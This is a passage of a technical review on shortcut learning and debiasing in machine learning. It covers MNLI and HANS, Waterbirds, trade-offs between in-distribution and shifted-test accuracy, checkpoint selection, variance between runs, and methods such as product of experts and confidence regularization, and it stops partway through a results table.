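# Evaluating debiased models on shifted test data: accuracy trade-offs, checkpoint selection and variance between runs

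## Shortcuts, debiasing and the two test sets

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the correct label in a model's training data but not in general. A debiasing method trains a model to rely less on a shortcut. Researchers test these methods both on data that resemble the training set and on shifted data, where the shortcut gives wrong answers. A good method raises accuracy on the shifted data and loses little on the ordinary data. How well a published result meets this standard depends on details that a results table may not show, such as which saved version of the model the researchers tested and how many times they trained it.

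In the usual example of a shortcut, an image classifier can label cows correctly by detecting grass, because most photographs of cows show pasture, but it then misses a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) also describes a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

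The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for the same problem, including spurious correlation, dataset bias and simplicity bias. It attributes shortcuts mostly to how people select data: one kind of example heavily outnumbers another, or a small sample contains a chance pattern. The "bias" in "debiasing" is therefore a regularity in a dataset. It overlaps with social bias only when the shortcut is a social category, as when a model relies on gender to recognize blond hair.

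A test on data like the training data cannot reveal a shortcut, as a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were also smaller. A network could therefore solve the task by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, and any of these rules would do well on new pictures with the same layout. The network had learned to use position, and when the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance.

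In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on data in which the link between shortcut and label is different or absent. An OOD score is evidence only about the shortcut whose link the test set changes or removes. For example, if a network recognises stars by counting pixels, a test set that only moves the stars would not reveal this.

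### MNLI and HANS

In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled "neutral". The usual training data is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including government reports, telephone calls and fiction. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The corpus has about 433,000 pairs, with 392,702 for training and 20,000 each for development and testing. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training set,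 so there is a "matched" evaluation set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the others. Both were collected in the same way, and researchers who study shortcuts generally count both as in-distribution.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives two MNLI pairs that a model could label correctly for a poor reason. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me", and the hypothesis contains "never". Crowdworkers tend to use negation when they have to write something false. According to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), 76% of the MNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs.

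*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, meaning a test set designed so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. In HANS, the shortcut is word overlap. The set targets three rules by which a model might predict entailment without working out what the sentences mean.

| Heuristic | Rule | Pair on which the rule is wrong |
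|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

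The rules nest, since a constituent is also a subsequence and a subsequence is also a case of lexical overlap. All three work well on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. A model may learn little even from the contradicting pairs, because 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so it could account for them with a separate rule about negation.

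HANS has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of thirty sentence templates, and the correct answer is entailment for half of them. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, so an average only slightly above that may reflect almost complete reliance on the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including the pretrained language model BERT. The models were nearly perfect on the entailment half but mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where the heuristics fail. The pairs are somewhat hard for people too, with crowdworkers averaging 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so their mistakes do not resemble the models'.

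Later models do better on HANS but are still far from perfect. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), BERT averaged 52.4% on all of HANS after standard training on MNLI, and RoBERTa, a more heavily pretrained successor, averaged 74.5%. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports accuracy on only the harder half, the non-entailment pairs, where a LLaMA model reached 39.2% and a Qwen model 45.1%. Those models learned the task from a small subset of MNLI, which may partly explain their low scores.

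### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset has a shortcut built in by design, unlike MNLI, where the shortcuts were unplanned. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The model has to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a puffin, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The training set has 4,795 images, which *ExMap* (2024) breaks down as follows.

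| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Landbirds on land make up 73% of the images and waterbirds on land 1.2%. A rule that predicts the type of bird from the background alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%, but wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

Each cell of the table is a group, a pairing of a label with a value of the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups, and it can be far below average accuracy. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, an image network scored 97.3% on average after standard training but 60.0% on its worst group, where guessing between the two labels would give 50%.

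Both accuracies for Waterbirds come from a single test set of 5,794 images. It is more balanced than the training set: within each class, half the birds appear on land and half on water. To estimate ID accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training set. Worst-group accuracy takes the place of OOD accuracy. They balanced the 1,199 validation images in the same way, because a validation set with the training proportions would hold about 14 waterbirds on land, and one image would move that group's accuracy by seven points. They acknowledge that a practitioner would ordinarily have a validation set as skewed as the training data, and that tuning on it would probably be harder and noisier.

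### What a debiasing method tries to do

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a model to minimize its average loss, a measure of error, on the training examples. A model can lower this average quickly by relying on a shortcut that works for most of the examples. Debiasing methods change the examples or how much each one counts toward the average.

One family of debiasing methods begins with a bias-only model, a weak model that uses only shortcut features. For HANS, these might include the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Examples that the weak model gets right then count for less when the main model trains, so the main model has to learn more from examples that the shortcut does not solve. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) point out in *Mind the Trade-off* that the examples given less weight are often good examples of the task, and that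 a model that learns less from them tends to do worse on the original distribution.

Other methods need to know which group each training example belongs to. The simplest discards data until every group is as small as the smallest, which on Waterbirds would leave 224 of 4,795 images. Group distributionally robust optimization, which Sagawa and colleagues studied, keeps all the data and gives more weight during training to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. A researcher can also add examples that contradict the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style sentence pairs to the MNLI training set, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. Since the new pairs came from the same templates as the test, the models might have just memorized the templates. To test this, they withheld some templates from training and found that what the models had learned carried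 over to some of these and not to others.

### From training to a reported number

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a debiasing method beats standard training on MNLI and HANS. The researcher first chooses the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. Training also needs a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A run is one complete training with one seed. During a run, the software can save the model's state at intervals, and each saved state is a checkpoint.

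The researcher then has many checkpoints but will report only one, or one per run, and the criterion for picking it is called the selection rule. The number of candidates can be very large. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and trained for 360 passes through the data on Waterbirds, which gives up to 18,000 combinations of setting and stopping point per method.

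Researchers most often select the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on an ID development set, which is held-out data from the training distribution. A model that relies on the shortcut does well on this set, so they may pick a checkpoint with a poor OOD score when the same run contained a much better one, and miss a real gain. Oracle selection leads to the opposite error. The researcher chooses the checkpoint using data from the shifted test distribution, and so reports an OOD score that nobody could have reached without already knowing the shift. This is tempting because, as Utama and colleagues remark, most OOD datasets have no development set of their own, and a researcher who wants to select on HANS-like data may have only HANS. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* avoids this by using HANS only as a diagnostic, not for selection. On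 Waterbirds, the balanced validation set is standard, so the usual procedure already uses data from the shifted distribution.

The researcher then tests the chosen checkpoint on both MNLI and HANS. A paper that stresses the OOD figure can make a trade look like an improvement. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, product of experts, a bias-only method, raised BERT's average accuracy on HANS from 52.41% to 63.84% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI's matched set from 84.61% to 83.72%. Most people would accept that trade, but whether they should depends on how often shifted cases occur in use. With a smaller gain or a larger loss, standard training and product of experts would simply be good at different things.

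Finally, the researcher repeats the training with other seeds, commonly for three runs in total, and averages the results. In *Change is Hard*, for example, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) try 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method, choose the best on validation data, train again with three seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. A gain can mislead if it comes from one lucky run, or from too few runs to give a stable average. In Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison, also over three seeds, the standard deviation for product of experts was 0.31 points on MNLI and 4.08 on HANS, which suggests that an OOD average is much less certain than an ID average from the same runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen compared 100 runs of BERT and found a spread of about one point on MNLI and 66 points on one type of HANS sentence.

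Researchers have studied these problems in different ways. Theoretical work derives conditions under which giving up a shortcut must lower ID accuracy. Controlled comparisons train several methods on the same language data, and an audit of visual question answering (answering questions about pictures) examines tuning on the shifted test set. Some studies plot ID against OOD accuracy across many models. Others train one model many times with different seeds, or apply several selection rules to checkpoints from the same runs. Benchmarks evaluate many methods under one protocol on group datasets such as Waterbirds, and statistical tests help determine whether the difference between two averages exceeds the variation between runs.

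## Why ignoring a shortcut can lower accuracy on the original distribution

A model that stops using a shortcut may do worse on new data from the training distribution, even if nothing else about the model gets worse. The size of the drop in accuracy depends on how well the other features predict the label.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier must choose between two equally common labels and has two clues, the real evidence and a shortcut. Half of the examples are easy and half are hard, and the classifier can tell which are which. The real evidence points to the right label on 99% of the easy examples and 60% of the hard ones. In the training distribution, the shortcut is right 80% of the time on both halves, and its errors are independent of the errors in the real evidence.

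When the real evidence and the shortcut agree, the best prediction is the label they both indicate. When they disagree, the best prediction follows whichever is right more often, which is the real evidence on easy examples and the shortcut on hard ones. The best ID classifier therefore gets 99% of the easy half and 80% of the hard half right, or 89.5% overall. A classifier that ignores the shortcut but uses the real evidence as well as possible gets 99% and 60%, or 79.5% overall, which is 10 points lower.

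After a shift, the shortcut may predict the correct label less often. The real evidence is as reliable as before, so the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that evidence does not change.

| How often the shortcut is right | Follows the shortcut on hard examples | Ignores the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (training distribution) | 89.5% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 79.5% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 79.5% |

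Which classifier is more accurate depends on the mix of data it is used on. Let *q* be the share of cases that come from the original distribution, and suppose that the shortcut is right 20% of the time in the rest. The classifier that follows the shortcut then scores 89.5*q* + 59.5(1 − *q*), which is 59.5 + 30*q*. The classifier that ignores it scores 79.5, which is higher if less than two thirds of the cases come from the original distribution. If the shortcut is right 50% of the time after the shift, that threshold falls to one third. If it is still right more than 60% of the time, ignoring it always lowers accuracy, because the shortcut still predicts the hard examples better than the real evidence does.

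This calculation assumes that the user knows the mix and cares only about the average. A user who knows neither the mix nor the shift might prefer a classifier that scores 79.5% everywhere to one that could score 59.5%. But someone who knew that the shortcut was now right only 20% of the time could do better on the shifted data than by ignoring it. Their classifier could predict the opposite of what the shortcut suggests on the hard examples and get back to 89.5%. Ignoring a shortcut therefore makes sense mainly for people who do not know how its link to the label will change.

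*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the classification of objects by shape, which determines the label, and color, a shortcut that agrees with the label in a proportion *p* of the training examples. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test data, color agrees with the label in a proportion 1 − *p* of cases. As *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.98, the training accuracy of a standard model rises toward 99% and its OOD accuracy falls to 14%, while a predictor that uses only shape stays near 85% on both. The fall in OOD accuracy reflects both a stronger shortcut and a larger shift, since raising *p* increases both.

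### When there is nothing to trade

If the real evidence in the example were instead right 85% of the time on hard examples, with the other numbers unchanged, it would beat the shortcut on both halves. The best ID classifier would then always follow the real evidence and score 92%, with or without access to the shortcut. A model that followed the shortcut on hard examples would score only 89.5%, so a method that stopped it from doing so would raise both ID and OOD accuracy. The toy pictures of stars and moons described earlier are an extreme case, because shape determines the label and a network that ignored position would lose no accuracy.

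Several weak shortcuts can together create a trade-off that none of them would create alone. Suppose there are two independent shortcuts, each right 80% of the time, and the real evidence is right on 85% of the hard examples. When both shortcuts contradict the evidence, they give odds of 16 to 1 for their answer, while the evidence gives less than 6 to 1 for its own. The best ID classifier therefore follows the shortcuts in those cases. It gets 91.2% of the hard examples right, compared with 85% for a classifier that uses only the evidence.

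Training minimizes a loss that depends on the model's confidence as well as its decisions. If a single shortcut is right 80% of the time and the other evidence 85% of the time, the model should be about 96% confident when the two agree and 59% confident when they disagree. A model that ignores the shortcut makes the same decisions but is 85% confident in both cases, so its average loss is higher. Standard training therefore favors using a shortcut even where it cannot improve accuracy.

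### Necessary and avoidable losses

These examples suggest dividing any loss of ID accuracy into a necessary part and an avoidable part. The necessary part is the gap between the best possible classifier that uses the shortcut and the best possible classifier that does not. No training method can remove this gap, because the shortcut carries information about the label that the other features lack. In the worked example, it is 10 points. The avoidable part is the gap between the best classifier without the shortcut and the one that the debiasing method produced. If a debiased model scored 75% in the worked example, 4.5 points of its loss would be avoidable.

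Published comparisons measure the difference in accuracy between a debiased model and a standard one. Standard training also falls short of the best possible classifier, so the measured drop can be smaller than the loss that ignoring the shortcut makes necessary, and the debiased model can even be more accurate.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives three reasons why accuracy may fall when a model loses a shortcut. The remaining features may be too noisy or too limited to predict the label accurately. The method that removes the shortcut may also damage other features. Finally, the model may generalize differently from the same limited data without the shortcut. The first loss is unavoidable, but the other two can be avoided, at least in principle.

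### A linear model with invariant and spurious features

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves that a trade-off can arise even in linear regression. The model predicts a number, *y*, from invariant and spurious features. *y* is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus some noise, with the same weights in ID and OOD data. Each spurious feature is a noisy copy of *y*, and the amount of noise differs between the two distributions. Adding one more spurious feature and refitting the regression on ID data always lowers the mean squared error on ID data. It raises the error on OOD data if the noise in the new feature differs enough between the two distributions.

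Suppose that a regression on the invariant features has a mean squared error of 1, all from noise in *y*. The researcher then adds a feature that is a copy of *y* plus noise with variance 0.25. The regression uses the copy to estimate the part of *y* that the invariant features miss, and the best weight for this correction is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The ID error drops from 1 to 0.2. If the variance of the copy's noise changes to *v* after the shift, the fitted model's error is 0.04 + 0.64*v*.

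At *v* = 0.5, twice the original noise, the error is 0.36, still much lower than that of the model that ignores the spurious feature. At *v* = 1.5 the two models have equal error. At *v* = 3 the error is 1.96, almost twice that of the model that ignores the feature. The feature is still useful at that noise level, because a regression fitted to the shifted data would give it a weight of 0.25 and reach an error of 0.75. The original model does worse because it keeps a weight that suited the old noise level. The proof by Teney and colleagues splits the OOD error in the same way, into the lowest error that the chosen features allow on OOD data and the additional error from using weights fitted to ID data.

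In this model, the shortcut becomes less reliable without reversing, and that is enough to penalize reliance on it. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a related condition, that a test can reveal whether a model avoids shortcuts only if the shift reverses the shortcut's correlation with the label or sufficiently weakens its signal relative to the noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such tests should not show a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. If they do, the shift was probably too mild to penalize reliance on the shortcut.

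Teney and colleagues use the linear model to describe informally what to expect as a shift grows. With a very small shift, such as the one between ImageNet and a later replication of it, few features change their meaning, and models with better ID accuracy also have better OOD accuracy. With a larger shift, many models may have the same ID accuracy but differ widely in OOD accuracy, because the training data do not determine which features a model should use. Teney and colleagues call this underspecification. They call it misspecification when training for ID accuracy actively favors the wrong features, so that the best ID model is not the best OOD model. Under an extreme shift, almost every feature that was useful in training is misleading, and it is very hard for any model to do well. The theorem does not give the boundaries between these regimes.

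### A loss that more data cannot remove

The best-known theorem about an unavoidable loss of accuracy comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. An adversary can choose the worst change for each input, whereas a test set such as HANS applies one fixed shift, but the conflict is similar. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study a task with two labels, +1 and −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The task also has *d* weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and an average slightly above zero for one label and equally far below zero for the other.

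Each weak feature has a mean of only 0.03 in the direction of the label, so it predicts the label poorly alone. The average of 10,000 of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can shift each feature by 0.06 can turn every mean of 0.03 into −0.03, which gives the average the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

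Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary data has an accuracy of at most 19δ against this adversary. More generally, the factor is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the reliability of the strong feature. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with 96% at most 76%. The bound holds because an attacked example looks like an ordinary example of the opposite label, apart from the strong feature. If the classifier labels an attacked input correctly, it mislabels the same input when it occurs unaltered with the other label. Such inputs are at most 19 times as common under attack as in ordinary data with that other label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both measures, so full robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by about 5 points.

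The theorem concerns the distribution itself, so it holds for any number of training examples. In image experiments, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when data were plentiful. The extra constraint kept the model from learning accidental patterns when it had few examples, but with many examples it mainly kept the model from using patterns that were real but fragile.

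*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that natural images resemble this task, because in standard image datasets the images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust to small changes. It concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods. This is good evidence that a suitable classifier exists for those test sets, but it does not show how to train one. The result also concerns only small changes to an image. Putting a bird on the wrong background is a large change, so the distance between classes is little evidence about that case.

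### Losses that come from training on limited data

Khani and Liang study the opposite case, in which the shortcut contains no extra information. They assume a linear regression without noise, where the core features exactly determine both the target and the shortcut. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and they assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Even in this setting, removing the shortcut can lower accuracy.

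In the simplest example, there are two core features, and the target is twice the first plus twice the second. The shortcut equals the first feature plus α times the second. The only training example has a first feature of 1 and a second feature of 0, so its shortcut is 1 and its target is 2. Without the shortcut, the smallest-norm solution gives the first feature a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0. With the shortcut, the smallest-norm solution gives the first feature and the shortcut a weight of 1 each. Because the shortcut includes α times the second feature, the second feature's effective weight is α, while its true weight is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, this weight is closer to 2 than a weight of 0 would be, so removing the shortcut increases the error. If α is below 0 or above 4, removing the shortcut reduces the error.

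In general, using a shortcut helps if it relates to the target similarly in the directions the training data cover and in those that appear only in the test data. Whether it does cannot be known from the training data. Khani and Liang prove that, apart from special cases such as a shortcut exactly proportional to the target, neither the true weights nor the observed pairing of shortcut and target guarantees that removing the shortcut will help. This is true even of a balanced dataset, where each target value occurs equally often with each value of the shortcut. Removing one shortcut can also increase the weight on another.

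To remedy this loss, Khani and Liang train a model with the shortcut, use it to label a large set of unlabeled examples, and then train a second model without the shortcut on the original and newly labeled examples. In the linear setting, given more independent unlabeled examples than features, the second model makes the same predictions as the first and is unaffected by changes in the shortcut. They also tested this method outside linear regression, on three datasets with 500 or 1,000 labeled examples each, and averaged 50 runs. In one dataset, the model had to name the left digit in a pair of handwritten digits, and the shortcut was the label of the right digit, which matched 90% of the time. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the target was lipstick and the shortcut was earrings. In the third, the target was whether a comment was toxic and the shortcut was identity terms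 such as "gay".

| Accuracy (%) | With shortcut | Without shortcut | Without shortcut, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs, all | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Digit pairs with different digits | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 |
| CelebA, all | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| CelebA, earrings but no lipstick | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Toxic comments, all | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

The average losses are about a point or less, and self-training recovers between half and all of them. On the digit pairs, the gap also shrank as the number of labeled examples grew, as expected of an avoidable loss. The loss on the toxic comments was harder to fix. Khani and Liang explain that some comments are toxic about one group and harmless about another, so part of the loss is necessary. They also found annotators' mistakes, such as a toxic label on "username is gay". A model that uses the identity term can gain ID accuracy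 by reproducing such mistakes, so part of the necessary loss can come from no longer matching wrong labels.

The choice of regularization can have a similar effect. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyze ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights, on data in which only the core features affect the label. They measure reliance on the shortcut by replacing an example's core features with those of an unrelated example, such as pasting a truck over the boat in a seaside photograph, and checking whether the model's output still tracks the original label. With no penalty and more examples than features, this reliance is zero on average. As the penalty grows, the ID loss at first falls while the reliance rises.

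Under some conditions on the data, chiefly that there are many examples relative to features, Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest ID loss lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still rises as the penalty grows. A researcher who tunes the penalty on an ID development set will therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut. But the loss curve is flat at its lowest point, so a slightly weaker penalty would generally reduce this reliance while raising ID loss very little.

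Two other results link poor OOD performance to how a model fits its training set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), ID and OOD accuracy on colored digits rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. On a second image dataset with noisy labels, the two still rose together if training stopped before the model fitted the wrong labels.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers that place the boundary midway between the outermost examples of each class. A large sample from a bell curve usually contains more extreme values than a small one. The most extreme of 10,000 examples is typically 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.5 for 100 examples. The larger class therefore pushes the boundary toward the smaller one, by about 0.7 standard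 deviations for these sample sizes. Groups of unequal size tilt the boundary for the same reason. Discarding examples until the groups are equal in size restores the symmetry and lowers the worst-group error. With uniformly distributed data, which have no extreme values, discarding makes no difference.

### Finding out what to ignore

All of these arguments assume that the shortcut has already been identified. Otherwise, a method must infer it, usually from several training environments in which the shortcut is related to the label in different ways. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show that this can be impossible even with unlimited data if the shortcut behaves the same way in every environment. If the environments do differ, in enough directions, the number of examples needed from each one is inversely proportional to the number of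 environments and to the square of the difference between them. Halving the difference quadruples the examples needed from each environment, while halving the number of environments doubles them, so a few very different hospitals would be more useful than many similar ones.

Even with enough data, finding the invariant feature may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets from which an exhaustive search could identify the invariant feature with a moderate number of examples, but on which any fast algorithm that succeeded would also solve another problem that they assume to be intractable. The result depends on that assumption and concerns specially built worst cases, but it means that no practical method might be able to avoid a loss that is avoidable in principle.

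Other methods keep the shortcut and try to work out where it holds. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate the potential gain in a model with one core feature and a shortcut twice as strong. The shortcut holds in one group of examples and is reversed in the other. A single classifier that must do equally well on both groups has to ignore the shortcut, and errs on 15.9% of each. Separate classifiers for the two groups would err on only 1.3%. This gap of 14.6 points is best read as a ceiling on the gain, because anyone who knew for certain whether the shortcut agreed with the label could infer the label from the shortcut. Garg and colleagues note that the benefit depends on how accurately their method sorts examples into groups.

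### From simple models to real networks

In most of these models, the core features and the shortcut are separate quantities with known distributions, so it is clear how much of the accuracy loss is necessary and how much is avoidable. In a real experiment, this is usually unknown, because a neural network builds its own features from pixels or words, and no one can list them and calculate the best accuracy possible without the shortcut. For example, when product of experts lowers BERT's accuracy on MNLI, word overlap may contain information about entailment that the model cannot get elsewhere, or the method may weaken the training signal.

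The same ambiguity affects larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two vision-language models on growing numbers of examples that break a shortcut. Their accuracy rose on shortcut-breaking examples of kinds they had not trained on, and fell on ordinary examples. This would happen if the trade-off were necessary, but also if fine-tuning on unusual examples had made the models worse at ordinary ones.

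In comparisons with neural networks, the theory has predicted the direction of an effect better than the details. Khani and Liang's linear result implies that self-training reproduces the predictions of the model that uses the shortcut, including its mistakes. On CelebA, self-training kept most of that model's average accuracy but raised accuracy on people with earrings and no lipstick from 33.3% to 58.7%. Bombari and Mondelli found that a small neural network still relied on the shortcut with almost no penalty on its weights, whereas ordinary linear regression would not. They trace the difference to the network's many parameters, which in a simplified network act like a weight penalty even when none is set.

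If some method matches the standard model's ID accuracy and has higher OOD accuracy, other methods' losses of ID accuracy on that dataset were at least partly avoidable. If no method does so, the losses may still be avoidable, because a better method could turn up. Teney and colleagues make this point about their own trade-off curves on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where methods that build in extra knowledge of the task exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy on those curves.

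## Controlled comparisons of debiasing methods on language tasks

A controlled comparison trains the same network on the same data with several debiasing methods and tests every version on the same ID and OOD sets. This shows whether one method loses ID accuracy that another keeps. Such comparisons on language tasks often include product of experts, learned-mixin and confidence regularization. All three begin with a bias-only model and differ in how they use its output.

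### Product of experts

The researcher first trains the bias-only model. For word overlap, Utama and colleagues gave it only measures of how similar the words of the two sentences are. The researcher then freezes this model and trains the main model, which reads the full sentences. For each training example, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

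*p′ₖ* = *pₖbₖ* / Σⱼ *pⱼbⱼ*

Here *pₖ* is the main model's probability for label *k*, and *bₖ* is the bias-only model's. The loss depends on the combined probability *p′*, but training changes only the main model. At test time the researcher discards the bias-only model.

Suppose the main model gives the right label a probability of 0.4 and the two wrong labels 0.3 each, while the bias-only model gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The products are 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015, so the combined probability of the right label is 0.36/0.39, or about 0.92. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the right label's score is 1 minus that label's probability, which is 0.6 in standard training and about 0.08 with product of experts, about an eighth as much.

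| Bias-only model's probability for the right label | Combined probability | Gradient | Compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | about an eighth |
| 0.33 (a pure guess) | 0.40 | 0.60 | the same |
| 0.05, with 0.9 on one wrong label | 0.07 | 0.93 | about 1.6 times |

The main model therefore learns most from examples where the shortcut leads to the wrong label. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) derived the same behavior for a method that also multiplies the two models' probabilities. They show that the method maximizes the standard objective plus an extra term, −log Σ *pₖbₖ*, which is larger when the two models' probabilities overlap less. If the bias-only model is certain and right, the gradient is zero, so the main model learns nothing from the example.

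In an ideal case, the result is a classifier that ignores the shortcut. If the labels are equally common, and the shortcut and the other evidence are independent given the label, the best prediction from both is the rescaled product of the best predictions from each. If the bias-only model also captures exactly the shortcut, the main model learns only from the other evidence. In the previous section's worked example, this main model would score 79.5% instead of 89.5% on ID data.

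The main model can also lose accuracy unnecessarily. If it gave the right label only 0.1 and the wrong labels 0.45 each, the product in the example would still give the right label a probability of 0.67. Training therefore does little to make the main model solve such an example alone, even when the real evidence would be enough.

### Learned-mixin and confidence regularization

Christopher Clark, Mark Yatskar and Luke Zettlemoyer proposed learned-mixin in 2019. The main model learns, for each example, how much the bias-only model's output should count. In effect, the method raises the bias-only probabilities to a learned power before multiplying them by the main model's probabilities. A power of 0 gives standard training and a power of 1 gives product of experts. With a power of 0.5, the combined probability in the example above is 0.74, and the gradient is 44% of its usual size. A penalty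 discourages the model from ignoring the bias-only model, and the researcher must choose the penalty's weight.

Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularization to keep a training signal on every example. It has four steps.

1. Train a teacher, which is an ordinary BERT model, on the original data.
2. Find β, the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label of each example.
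3. Raise the teacher's probabilities *p̂* to the power 1 − β and rescale them: *Sⱼ* = *p̂ⱼ*^(1−β) / Σₖ *p̂ₖ*^(1−β).
4. Train a new BERT model, the student, to reproduce these softened probabilities.

If the teacher gives the three labels 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the student's targets are as follows.

| β | Targets for the three labels |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87, 0.06, 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.68, 0.16, 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |

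Unless β is exactly 1, the teacher's top label keeps the highest target, so the student still learns which label to choose on examples that the shortcut solves, but with less confidence. The method adds no hyperparameters, so it needs no development set from the challenge data. Utama and colleagues had no such set for tuning learned-mixin's penalty, so they kept its default weight.

### Results on three tasks

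Utama and colleagues trained BERT five times with each of three methods on each of three tasks, using the same bias-only model for all the methods. On natural language inference, they tackled two shortcuts separately. The OOD test was HANS for word overlap and MNLI-hard for words in the hypothesis that give away the label. MNLI-hard is the part of the MNLI test sets that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. The second task used FEVER, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Some words in the claim predict the label, and FEVER-Symmetric is a challenge set built to make those words unreliable. It has two versions of 712 pairs each.

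| Accuracy (%) | Standard training | Learned-mixin | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 64.9 ± 2.4 | 69.2 ± 2.6 | 69.1 ± 1.2 |
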